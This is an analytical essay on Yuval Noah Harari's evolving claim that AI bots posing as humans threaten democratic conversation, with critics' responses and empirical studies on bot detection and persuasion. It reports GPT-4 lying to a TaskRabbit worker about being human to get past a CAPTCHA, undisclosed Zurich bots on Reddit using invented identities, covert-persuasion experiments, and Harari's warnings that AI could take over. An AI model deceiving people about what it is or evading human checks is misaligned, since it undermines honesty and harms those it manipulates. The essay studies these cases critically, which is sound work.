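# Yuval Noah Harari's claim that AI bots posing as humans could end democratic conversation

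## What Harari said, where and when

Yuval Noah Harari is an Israeli historian and philosopher who has lectured at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and is a research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His books, which include *Sapiens*, *Homo Deus* and *Nexus*, have sold more than 50 million copies, as Jiménez Barca noted in the El País interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026).

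Since the spring of 2023, Harari has argued that democracy is a conversation among citizens, and that this conversation could fail once AI programs can pass for people in it. He means bots, which are software accounts that post or chat online. Early bots, which predate the current AI boom, mostly passed along what people had written. A bot that runs on a modern language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) writes its own messages and can sustain a long discussion. Harari has made the argument in an essay for The Economist, another for The New York Times, a book and many public appearances, and both his wording and the law he wants have changed from one to the next.

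### The Economist essay and the Montreux talk

The best-known version appeared in The Economist on 28 April 2023 as *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. The Israeli news site Ynet reprinted the whole text as *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*. Most of the essay is about language in general. Harari reasoned that people built law, money and religion out of stories, so an AI that masters language gains power over all of them. Democracy comes up only near the end, where he answers the objection that more ruthless regimes will overtake democracies if democracies slow the release of AI. He thought the opposite, because careless release would cause chaos, which benefits autocrats. "Democracy is a conversation, and conversations rely on language," he wrote. An AI that hacks language "could destroy our ability to have meaningful conversations",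 and democracy along with it.

The famous line comes a paragraph later, as Harari's reason for proposing a law. The "first regulation I would suggest", he wrote, is to require AI to disclose that it is an AI (a disclosure rule, for short). If he is having a conversation with someone and "cannot tell whether it is a human or an AI", he argued, "that's the end of democracy". He ended by assuring readers that a human had generated the text, then asking whether one really had.

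The next day he gave much the same text as a talk at the Frontiers Forum in Montreux, Switzerland, to an audience that had come to discuss the ecological crisis. In the transcript, Harari's *AI And The Future Of Humanity* (2023), he defines democracy a little more fully, as "a conversation between many people about what to do", whereas in a dictatorship one person dictates. He repeated the closing line almost word for word, then added, "Because that's the end of meaningful public conversations." In the essay the conversations were "meaningful" but not "public", and the added word moves the harm from Harari's own exchange with a stranger to the debate of a whole country.

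### Montréal, Geneva and London, 2023

Less than four weeks later, on 24 May, Harari joined the C2 Montréal business conference by video for a discussion with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Quebec AI institute Mila. Both men had recently signed an open letter asking for a pause on AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023), Harari said that in any exchange "you need to know whether it's a human or an AI". Without that knowledge, he said, "the public conversation collapses, and democracy cannot survive". This is perhaps his clearest short statement of the claim. He still starts from a one-to-one conversation, but now says explicitly that the public conversation would collapse.

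At the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva that July, Harari imagined a social media platform with "millions, potentially billions, of bots" whose posts are more convincing than anything people write and better tailored to each reader, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Tech execs should face '20 years in jail'*. If this is allowed, Harari said, "humans have completely lost control of the public conversation" and democracy becomes "completely unworkable". He compared the threat fake people pose to society with the threat fake money poses to the financial system. If fake people are allowed, he said, "trust will collapse" and so will free societies, though dictatorships might survive. He similarly told the political scientist Ian Bremmer, in GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari*, that AI could "destroy trust between people and destroy the ability to have a conversation".

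Harari debated Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, in London on 11 September 2023. The video of the debate is Harari's *What does the AI revolution mean for our future?* (2023). Conversational Leadership, a website about dialogue at work, includes a passage from it on the page *Democracy is a conversation*. Harari said that in the Middle Ages millions of people could not converse because they had no means of reaching one another. He said the new danger is an online space full of "non-human entities that maybe masquerade as human beings". He concluded that "conversation collapses" in that situation "unless we have some guardrails".

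Harari appears to have written only one essay for The Economist that makes this claim, in April 2023. The Economist also brought him and Suleyman together for the September debate, and its editor-in-chief interviewed him in August 2026.

### The New York Times essay and *Nexus*

On 4 September 2024 The New York Times published Harari's "What Happens When the Bots Compete for Your Love?". A blogger at the City University of New York reprinted it in full the next day (Tony, *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, 2024). The essay opens with the familiar sentence "Democracy is a conversation". Its main subject is what Harari calls fake intimacy, a person's emotional attachment to an AI that has no feelings of its own, which someone can use to sway that person's vote or purchases. He had raised this in 2023, but less prominently.

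Harari replaced the line about the end of democracy with the milder claim that bots like GPT-4 "pose new dangers to the democratic conversation". But he made his demand stronger, writing that "democracies should protect themselves by banning counterfeit humans". He used "counterfeit human" to mean an AI that someone presents to others as a real person, and his example was a social media bot that pretends to be a human user.

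*Nexus*, Harari's history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, appeared the same month. Chapter 9 is titled "Democracies: Can We Still Hold a Conversation?" Philosophy Now's review, *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, reports that he sees two dangers to democracy: digital totalitarianism and "digital anarchy", in which bad actors foster chaos in public debate. Bots posing as humans are part of the second danger. Harari was worried about more than bots well before 2026. On the first page of the prologue, he warned that AI could "escape our control and enslave or annihilate us".

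### From a disclosure rule to a ban

Harari's remedy changed faster than his diagnosis did.

| Date | Occasion | What he asked for | Penalty he named | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 29 April 2023 | Economist essay; Frontiers Forum, Montreux | AI must disclose that it is an AI | None | Harari |
| 24 May 2023 | C2 Montréal | Rules against counterfeiting humans; people sign up for social media in person, on paper | None reported | Mila |
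| July 2023 | AI for Good summit, Geneva | Nobody may pass a bot off in public as a real person | 20 years in jail | Mollman |
| 4 September 2024 | New York Times essay | A ban on counterfeit humans | None | Tony |

Harari's proposed 20-year prison term made headlines. It would apply to anyone who fakes people and to anyone who lets fake people onto a platform "without taking effective countermeasures". He introduced it with a joke, "maybe we don't execute you", so he probably meant the figure to convey that the penalty should be severe. He predicted that technology companies facing such a penalty would quickly find ways to keep fake people out. He did not repeat the figure in the New York Times.

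Harari's calls for disclosure, prison terms and a ban overlapped. He made the comparison with counterfeit money, on which the ban rests, in Montréal less than a month after the essay. His Geneva proposal amounted to a ban, though he didn't call it one. He also kept supporting disclosure. In Geneva he said he had no wish to outlaw the making of bots, and that an AI doctor could be "extremely helpful" so long as patients know that it isn't human. In 2024 he welcomed AIs into classrooms and clinics "provided they identify themselves". But he did change what the law would punish and whom it would hold responsible. A disclosure rule requires a label, while an impersonation ban makes it an offence to pass an AI off as a person, and the Geneva version also holds the platform's managers guilty.

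In Montreux he had asked governments for a different ban, on the release of any more "revolutionary AI tools" until developers had made them safe. It would have applied whether or not the tools posed as humans.

### How people misremember the line

Harari wrote that if people cannot tell humans from AIs, democracy ends, and that the law should therefore make sure they can. Short retellings reduce this to a claim that AI will end democracy or has already done so. They leave out the condition, which turns his statement into a flat prediction, and the proposed law, which makes him seem to say that nothing can be done, close to the opposite of what he meant.

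Headlines cause some of this distortion. Vanham and Gordon's *'Sapiens' author Yuval Noah Harari warns that A.I. could erode trust* (2023), a Fortune newsletter on the Geneva appearance, ran under a headline that AI could "kill all democracies", which omitted the rule meant to prevent this. The commentary at Conversational Leadership explains only the first half of the argument, presenting "democracy is a conversation" as praise for listening and the exchange of ideas. It leaves out the bots, although the passage it quotes from the London debate is almost entirely about them.

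Harari is partly to blame, because the line is loosely worded. Taken literally, the Economist version means that democracy ends when one person fails to recognise one bot in one conversation, which is implausible and doesn't fit the "could" in his own preceding paragraph. The sentence added in Montreux, the millions of bots in Geneva and the crowded online space he described in London suggest a much more plausible claim, that democracy is in trouble when citizens in general can no longer tell who is human in the places where they argue about politics. But this claim is less precise, because Harari has never said how many bots it would take or how much of a country's debate they would have to reach.

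### 2025 and 2026: the bots recede

Harari has not withdrawn the argument, but he now gives it much less room and has reversed the order of causes. In Geneva he said that fake people would destroy trust, but at Keio University in Tokyo on 16 March 2025 he said that trust had already gone. "The biggest crisis in the world is not AI," he said, according to Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), and he argued that people's distrust of one another makes AI so dangerous. He also repeated a point about free speech that he had made in Montréal ("Bots don't have free speech or rights, humans do") and again in the New York Times, but this time he used it mainly against the recommendation algorithms that choose what people see, and against the companies that profit when those algorithms push hateful conspiracy theories.

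At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari discussed whether countries should recognise AIs as legal persons, with rights such as owning property or suing in court. He compared AIs to immigrants who cross borders at the speed of light, and used social media as an example of what happens when leaders put off such a decision. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that bots on social media "have been operating as functional persons for at least a decade" and that leaders who object to that "should have acted 10 years ago". In Geneva, however, he had said that faking people in this way was technically impossible until the new AI arrived. The two statements are consistent only if a "functional person" is something less than a counterfeit human, perhaps an account that posts and gathers followers but could not carry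 on an argument.

By August, when Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist interviewed him, Harari's main theme was control. He said that AI will take over within ten years if the race to build ever stronger AI continues, but that in 2026 people are still in charge and the outcome is not inevitable. The headline of the Russian translation, which means "AI will defeat us", again left out the condition (ИноСМИ's *"ИИ нас победит": ученый сделал мрачный прогноз о будущем человечества* (2026)). Harari also gave a third version of his argument about trust. He no longer expected trust to collapse, but thought it was moving from humans to machines, and he pointed to people who despise journalists yet rely completely on the algorithm that arranges their news feed. This differs from his worry in 2023, because someone who knowingly prefers an AI to a human has not been deceived, and a disclosure rule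 would not help them.

Harari kept the same emphasis on the evening of 5 October 2026 at London's Union Chapel, where he spoke with Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who won the Nobel peace prize in 2021. In the edited extract published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he warned against the race to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, because there is "no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one". He also repeated his complaint, made in Montréal three years earlier, that people have the most sophisticated information technology in history but can no longer agree. In that extract, he does not blame this on bots that pose as people. In Prague the following month, he again discussed how humans might lose control of AI, according to K-News' *Харари* (2026), whose writer found him calmer than usual.

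## Why he thinks democracy would fail, and what critics answer

Harari makes his case in pieces, across essays, interviews and *Nexus*. In its strongest form it has five steps.

1. Large democracies became possible only with newspapers, the telegraph and radio. They therefore depend on information technology, and a big change in that technology can undo them.
2. A democracy needs a free public conversation, and enough order and trust for the conversation to settle anything.
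3. Anyone who argues about politics with a hidden bot loses twice. The bot is not open to persuasion, and the person gives away information that helps it persuade them.
4. Fake intimacy makes this influence stronger, and bots can offer it to millions of people at once.
5. When nobody knows who is real, people stop trusting one another. Democracies cannot work without that trust, but dictatorships can.

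Step 3 is the best of these. Step 2 depends on how one defines democracy, and step 5 is a forecast that some of Harari's own remarks weaken.

### Newspapers, telegraph, radio

In the New York Times essay that Tony reprinted, Harari argued that premodern democracies existed only on a small scale, in tribes or city-states such as Athens and Rome, because no technology allowed millions of people to talk with one another. Modern information technology removed that limit, so he expects any major change in it to bring political upheaval. He held a version of this view well before ChatGPT. Democracy Digest quotes an essay he wrote for The Atlantic around the time of his 2018 book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, in which he said the success of liberal ideals had "depended on unique technological conditions that may prove ephemeral". His main worry in that passage was that AI might wipe out democracies'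 advantage over dictatorships in processing information, not that bots would pose as humans.

*The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, Reason's review of *Nexus*, counters that the Roman Republic fell partly because its information networks were strong. Julius Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul but stayed popular at home through his *Commentaries*, which he wrote quickly and rushed to Rome, where speakers probably recited them to large crowds. The review also criticizes Harari for leaving out the usual explanations for the Republic's fall, such as failed land reform and political brinkmanship.

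This weakens Harari's argument less than it seems to. He says himself that radio and the telegraph made modern totalitarianism possible as well as modern democracy. The reviewer also concedes that Harari sometimes claims only that Rome could not have run a mass democracy across its whole empire, and responds to that claim with "maybe so." In *News and Democratic Society*, the historian of journalism Michael Schudson (2008) raises a different doubt. He notes that the press played little part in the calculations of the thinkers around the American and French revolutions. But they still relied on it, because they published their arguments in pamphlets and weekly newspapers.

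The gap is in the inference. If large democracies need mass communication, losing it would be fatal to them, but bots add speakers without taking away newspapers or radio. Step 1 gives a reason to watch any new information technology closely, but Harari needs the later steps to show that this one does harm.

### Conversation or elections

Harari considers "free public conversation on key issues" necessary for democracy, according to Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*. But he doesn't think freedom is enough: "Anarchy is not democracy," he told Nathan Gardels in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, describing democracy as a middle path between anarchy and dictatorship. In a democracy, citizens see their opponents as rivals who are wrong about policy. Once they see them as enemies, he said, every election becomes a war of survival, and the losers have no reason to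 accept the result.

Many political theorists would reject this starting point. Adam Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), defends the view that democracy is just a system in which people choose their rulers in competitive elections. Its great merit is that people can change their government without killing one another. To show how little else this requires, he imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes more than half of what there is to divide and the loser takes the rest, until the next toss. Peace holds if both sides expect to do better, over this and future rounds, by accepting the tosses than by fighting, even if they never discuss anything.

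Przeworski thinks voting shows each side how many people would resist if the other side grabbed too much. But he insists that a government's authority to coerce people comes from the vote, whatever reasons they exchanged beforehand, and he warns that deliberation may only harden opposing views. He also found that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976, when its income per head was $6,055 in 1985 prices. That record predates social media, so it cannot show how bots might affect democracy, but it does suggest that wealth has helped democracies survive a good deal of bad public debate.

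On this account, a country whose forums are full of bots is still a democracy as long as it counts the votes honestly and the losers leave office. Harari answers, in the interview with Gardels, that "elections by themselves are not enough". Rulers in Russia and Venezuela kept holding elections after they had gained control of the courts and the media. Przeworski grants part of this. In a later essay, *Who Decides What Is Democratic*, he accepts that free elections have prerequisites, including civil and political rights and neutral electoral machinery, so the minimalist conception is "not so 'minimal'". But bots can ruin a conversation without taking away anyone's right to speak.

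There is a better reply to Przeworski, and his own coin toss supplies it. The losers wait because they believe that they can win next time. If they come to believe that the other side rigs the count, waiting is worth little to them and fighting looks better by comparison. Bots that spread such a belief widely enough could therefore endanger even the thinnest kind of democracy. Harari points out that Americans cannot agree on who won the 2020 presidential election. But that disagreement did not need convincing AI. In a CNN poll of March 2023, when ChatGPT was barely three months old, 63% of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents said that Joe Biden had not legitimately won. (A reader cited the poll in the comments under an article on Harari at Econlib, a free-market economics site.)

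The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, attacks the same premise with a different argument. His main target is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who took up Harari's warning in The Atlantic a few weeks after the Economist essay. Dennett wrote that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that fake people would destroy it. Schliesser replies that no large democracy has ever worked like that. Modern societies divide knowledge among so many specialists that informed consent is probably an impossible ideal, and people have abused the ideal to argue for taking the vote away from others. In practice, he says, democracies make up for what citizens don't know through imperfect, overlapping institutions such as parties, the press, interest groups, consumer associations, academics and government bureaucracies.

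Schliesser adds that digital life is only part of civilisation, since politicians still have to vote in person. One of his readers gives the example of a local school board, where a fake parent can join the online argument before a meeting but cannot attend in person. Another reader points out that school boards moved to Zoom during the pandemic and that some people want to keep the option. The exchange shows that meeting in person gives considerable protection, but that a community can easily give it up for convenience. Many of the institutions on Schliesser's list also learn what the public thinks partly from what people post and send, so they would offer weaker protection if bots misled them too.

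Harari's phrase "the end of democracy" covers two harms that bots could do separately, since they could make public decisions worse for decades without ending elected government. Alexander Prescott-Couch draws on this kind of distinction in *Democracy and the Contemporary Media*, which asks how covert propaganda and fake news are a problem for democracy and separates bad political outcomes from the other values at stake. Schliesser's argument about institutions and Przeworski's about elections give good reasons to doubt that bots would end elected government, but much weaker reasons to doubt that they would make public decisions worse.

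### Losing twice

The core of Harari's case is what happens when people debate politics with a bot that impersonates a human. In the New York Times essay he wrote that "we lose twice". First, people waste their time, because a propaganda bot is "just not open to persuasion". Second, the longer they talk, the more they reveal about themselves, which helps the bot sharpen its arguments. The earlier Economist essay also described the wasted time and said that an AI could hone its messages, but it did not say that people help the bot do this by revealing more about themselves.

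As evidence that a bot would lie about what it is, Harari cites a test of GPT-4 before its release. The model could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep bots out, so it asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to do it. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. This shows that a language model can tell a plausible lie about being human when lying helps it complete a task. But the worker was doing a small paid job, so the test isn't evidence that the model can change anyone's politics.

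Anonymous political writing suggests that democracy can survive not knowing who is behind an account. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay argued for the American constitution under the name "Publius", and their readers managed without knowing who was speaking. But those readers knew that Publius was human. A pseudonymous human can lose an argument, change their mind and then vote differently. A chatbot may concede a point, and many do so readily, but nobody has been persuaded, because whoever runs the bot still wants what they wanted before.

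The defence is good, but it supports a slightly different claim from Harari's. A paid propagandist isn't open to persuasion either, and may study an opponent just as carefully, so the "lose twice" argument also applies to humans who argue in bad faith. AI reduces the need for a salaried propagandist, or at least a person with time to spare, which used to limit how much bad-faith argument anyone would meet.

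Public arguments online also have an audience. Someone who replies to a stubborn stranger often doesn't expect to convert the stranger and is writing for the people who read along. In that case the effort isn't wasted, even if the stranger is a bot. This largely removes Harari's first loss in public threads, but not in private messages, which have no onlookers. It doesn't reduce the second loss. A bot also addresses the onlookers, and it can keep posting while the human sleeps.

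Some critics say the problem is not new. A commenter on Schliesser's article points out that humans already lie about politics on television and swindle lonely people on dating apps, and asks what AI adds beyond "making fraud slightly more efficient". MarkW, a commenter at Econlib, argues that "attention is scarce, not text". Millions of people already write political content for free and most of it goes unread, so a bot would still have to find someone willing to listen.

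Another reader there, Dylan, has a good answer. He had been playing along with a "wrong number" scam, in which a stranger pretends to text the wrong person, then chats for weeks or months before asking for money. People do listen to such strangers. For now a human has to type the messages, but Dylan imagines chatbots that do it better and remember everything the victim has said. So critics are right that these kinds of harm already exist, but that tells us little about how common they could become. If "slightly more efficient" turns out to mean a thousand times cheaper, they could become common enough to be a different problem.

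### Fake intimacy

Dylan's scam is close to what Harari means by fake intimacy. Harari argues that a friend can sway people's opinions in a way that mass media cannot, and that chatbots are gaining the "rather paradoxical ability to mass-produce intimate relationships".

He gives two cases. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that LaMDA, a chatbot he was working on, was conscious and afraid of being turned off. He went public, and Google fired him that July. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about LaMDA, but asks what else chatbots could get people to do if one could get Lemoine to risk his job. The other case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who at 19 broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged 5,280 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot girlfriend on the companion app Replika. Sarai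 replied "That's very wise" when he told it his plan.

Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a chatbot, and Chail met Sarai on an app for chatbot companions, so a label saying "this is an AI" would have told them nothing new. Dennett's theory of the intentional stance would explain why people grow attached to chatbots even when they know what they are. He argued that people naturally treat anything that talks sensibly as though it had beliefs and wishes, and that even experts find the habit almost impossible to resist. If he was right, fake intimacy is a separate danger that disclosure will only partly cure. Harari's two cases support his worry about attachment to machines, but they do little to support his claim about bots that pass as people.

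Bots that hide their identity could still make things worse. Many people would never choose a relationship with an AI, but Harari argues that they might drift into one without knowing it, for instance while discussing climate change or abortion online. Human friends also disagree with one another, so much of their political influence cancels out across a country, whereas one campaign could run a million bots that all lean the same way.

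The Reason reviewer doubts that people are so easily led. According to the reviewer, Harari infers from some Americans' belief in the QAnon conspiracy theory that almost everyone will soon fall for ideologies written by AI. The reviewer objects that QAnon mostly attracts people who were already inclined to believe such things, and says that "much evidence" shows people's beliefs to be fairly stable, but cites none. Harari partly agrees. He notes that Chail apparently had mental difficulties before he met Sarai and thought of the assassination himself, and he expects the worst effects on "the weakest members of society". That harm would be serious, but narrower than machines swaying a whole electorate, and it would matter most in a close election.

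### Trust, order and the state

The last step in Harari's argument is that many bad conversations could make a political system fail. In his London debate with Suleyman, reprinted in part by Conversational Leadership, he described someone who sees a video or hears a voice and has "no idea if this is real". Frank S. Robinson's review of *Nexus* in Philosophy Now explains how distrust can spread. People who believe that others are untrustworthy start to behave accordingly, which gives the others a reason to distrust them. Bots would then damage even the conversations they took no part in, because people would be suspicious of every stranger. A dictatorship could survive this distrust because it needs people to obey orders, and its rulers may even prefer that people don't trust one another enough to organise.

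Harari has sometimes said that the damage has already begun. In an undated interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he called fake humans "one key reason" why people can no longer trust each other or hold a conversation. He offered no evidence for this, and in his New York Times essay he instead blames the damage up to 2024 on recommendation algorithms that learned to hold people's attention with greed, hate and fear.

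He is also not sure that dictatorships would fare better. In the same Spotmedia interview he said that they are "far more vulnerable to algorithmic takeover than democracies". An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". He told Gardels that dozens of Roman emperors fell to powerful subordinates and none to a democratic revolution, so a dictator who brings a superior AI into the palace should be terrified.

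Harari can hold both views without contradiction, since one concerns distrust among citizens and the other an AI that seizes power at the top, but they are in tension. The courts, governors and companies that would obstruct a scheming AI do not stop working because people can no longer trust strangers online. If dispersed power makes a democracy hard to capture, it should also help it survive a period of bad conversation. Schudson made a related point years earlier in *Shaking Hands*, a reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's worries about people who choose only the media they like. He wrote that the common experience public life needs comes from everyday life as well as from the media. Neighbours who share a school or a bus route have some grounds for trust that bots cannot affect.

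Free-market liberals instead fear what the state would do in the name of order. Pierre Lemieux, writing for Econlib, takes Harari's warning seriously. He describes a race to create something like intelligence and another to educate people well enough that robots, or tyrants who use robots, cannot swindle them. He thinks the future is bleak if the first finishes before the second. But he calls it a "tragic illusion" to expect the state to protect people from the robots, when it could unleash them against anyone who disobeys. He would rather leave AI free and spread among individuals, companies and decentralised governments.

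The Reason reviewer is harsher and finds Harari "especially bad on the subject of free expression". The reviewer quotes Harari's warning in *Nexus* that "free conversation must not slip into anarchy", and reads it as contempt for ordinary people who can now join a debate without permission from newspapers and other gatekeepers. Yet the reviewer also finds Harari's proposals "strangely muted". Schliesser shares some of Harari's fear but not his politics. Schliesser wants governments to start taking expert evidence and drafting careful laws, but warns that the fear of deception could push them too far, towards a surveillance society that would also destroy trust.

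These critics are right that a government with power over who may speak is dangerous, probably more dangerous than most bots. But Lemieux's alternative doesn't solve Harari's problem. Spreading AI widely prevents a monopoly on it, but it doesn't help citizens tell whether they are talking to a real person, and it gives more people access to convincing bots.

### How many bots would it take?

In the Spotmedia interview, Harari came closer than usual to naming a threshold, saying that democracy collapses "if most voices in a conversation belong to non-human agents". A simple calculation with made-up numbers illustrates why the share of bots matters and why "most" may be the wrong threshold.

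Suppose that talking politics with a human is worth 1 to a citizen, being manipulated by a bot is worth −3, and the citizen cannot tell humans from bots. If a fraction *p* of the speakers are bots, the average value of joining in is (1 − *p*) − 3*p*, or 1 − 4*p*. At 5% bots this is +0.80, so the citizen should keep talking. At 25% it is zero, and at 40% it is −0.60, so the citizen does better to stay out.

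Indistinguishability alone therefore does not end the conversation. In both cases the bots are perfect imitations, and only their number differs. The harm that each one does matters too:

| Cost of talking to one bot | Share of bots at which joining in stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |

Harari's "most voices" fits the top row, where a bot does as much harm as a human does good. If he is right about the double loss and fake intimacy, a bot should do more harm than that, and the threshold should be lower. If Reason's reviewer is right that people are hard to sway, a bot mostly wastes time, and the threshold could be above 50%. Onlookers also raise the threshold, because a public reply to a bot still has some value.

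Even a mediocre ability to spot bots helps. If 40 of 100 speakers are bots, and people recognise and ignore half the bots without ever mistaking a human for one, 60 humans and 20 bots remain. Bots then make up 25% of the remaining speakers, the share at which a citizen just breaks even by joining in.

The calculation also shows how a conversation could break down quickly. With 80 humans and 20 undetected bots, joining in is worth +0.20. If the 30 least patient humans leave and the bots stay, bots make up about 29% of the speakers. The value of joining in drops to −0.14, which gives the remaining humans a reason to leave too. This is the closest the example comes to the collapse Harari describes, and it starts while humans still outnumber bots by more than two to one.

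## What experiments and elections show

The calculation used invented numbers, but researchers have measured some of the real values: how often people recognise a bot, how much a hidden bot changes their opinions and, much less reliably, how many bots there are. Elections since 2023 also give some idea of whether public debate has suffered as Harari feared.

### Can people tell?

People mostly can't tell AI from humans in short text chats. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, and first released their results in 2025. A judge chatted for five minutes with a human and an AI at the same time, then had to pick the human. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73% of its games. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1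 in 56%, which was not statistically different from the rate for real people. Nearly 500 people took part, and the models also passed when the chats lasted 15 minutes.

Both models had a "persona" prompt telling them what sort of person to play. Without it, GPT-4.5's rate fell to 36%. Needing a prompt is a small obstacle, since anyone who runs a bot to deceive people will write one. The judges also knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to identify it. People arguing about abortion in a comment thread usually aren't looking for bots, but they can check an account's history, which the judges couldn't do.

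Bergen suspected that models could act human but were worse at working out how to do so on their own. In Finland in May 2026, a newer model, GPT-5.2, managed it after writing its own persona prompt from the instructions that human players received (Segersven and Henttonen 2026, *Cultural Competence in Context*). Segersven and Henttonen had expected it to fail, because AI companies have less Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs a good deal from the written language. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human, 16 mistook the AI for the human and three were undecided. Judges who went by writing style were wrong more often than right, mainly because they took slang as a sign of a human.

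The sample was only 33 answers. The judges got 17 right, so their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 35% to 68%. The model "passed" only in the sense that the judges did not do significantly better than chance.

People do a little better with whole discussions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants told real group conversations from AI-generated ones 61% of the time, though the models were older (GPT-4o and Llama 3). AI was still less convincing in speech in early 2026. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English conversations to be human up to 87% of the time, but judged every AI voice system tested to be human well below 50% of the time. Harari's premise therefore holds best in written exchanges between strangers, where much of online politics takes place.

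### Do hidden bots change minds?

In the best-known experiment on AI bots posing as humans, researchers from the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum r/changemyview between November 2024 and March 2025 without telling its users. The forum has almost four million users, who post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Users award a "delta" to commenters who change their view. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that the bots adopted false identities, including a male rape victim and a domestic violence counsellor.

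*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, reports that 17% of ordinary AI comments earned a delta, the forum's marker for a changed view, compared with 3% of comments by human users. Comments tailored to the poster's apparent age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics did about as well, at 18%. Comments from a version trained to imitate the forum's style earned one 9% of the time.

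The researchers wanted to avoid a weakness of laboratory studies, whose paid participants know they are being watched. One researcher checked each comment for harm before posting it, but nobody on the forum had consented. The university stood by its approval of the study and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer threatened legal action, and the university told 404 Media that the results would not be published (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*).

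The results are weak evidence. The team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because it dropped every post that was later deleted. If people who disliked the exchange were more likely to delete their posts, the bots would seem more persuasive than they were. The comparison with humans also wasn't randomised. The 3% rate for humans covers whatever other users happened to write, whereas the researchers' software selected suitable posts, drafted 16 replies to each and used the one that an AI judge ranked best. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a count of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. None of the bots disclosed that it was an AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the disguise helped.

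A less famous study tested the disguise directly. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, randomly assigned 5,198 people to watch one of two videos or to chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. In some chats it identified itself as an AI and in others as a human. The chats moved opinion by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the difference between the "human" and the AI was 0.00. The margin of error is about 0.065 points either way, so if the disguise had added much more than a fifth to the effect, the study should have picked it up. (Some participants may not have believed that the "human" was human, which would blur the comparison.)

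A bot that poses as a human may persuade people less than one they believe is an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which some participants thought they were talking to an AI and others to a fellow participant, though a language model wrote the replies in both cases. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, because they saw little point in arguing with something they thought couldn't be persuaded. Harari counts the effort people waste arguing with a propaganda bot as a loss, but in these experiments arguing back seems to have made people harder to persuade. The topics were trivial, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may defend their political views harder.

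A chatbot can also persuade covertly by hiding its purpose rather than its identity. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used the unmodified chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

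Everyone knew they were using a chatbot, so the study did not test bots posing as humans. The researchers hid only the chatbot's aim. The chatbot also had to wait for the user to mention the policy, while a bot on social media can start the argument itself. The open conversation came last, so its effect probably had less time to fade. The study does undermine the fear that an AI can gradually steer people who mostly want to talk about something else.

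When people do sit down to argue, AI is very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and did not tell them whether their partner was human or AI. In the studies of political opinion, AI beat every group of humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
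|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In another of their experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A chat with an AI raised the average gift by 21p and a chat with a professional fundraiser by 7p.

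AI's advantage came from the volume of text it produced. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When the researchers held it to about 55 words and a minute and a half per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and people rated it as more human. So anyone running a bot that poses as a human has to give up some persuasiveness for it to pass as one. Even the slower version argues as well as a champion debater, and a campaign could run thousands of copies.

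Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

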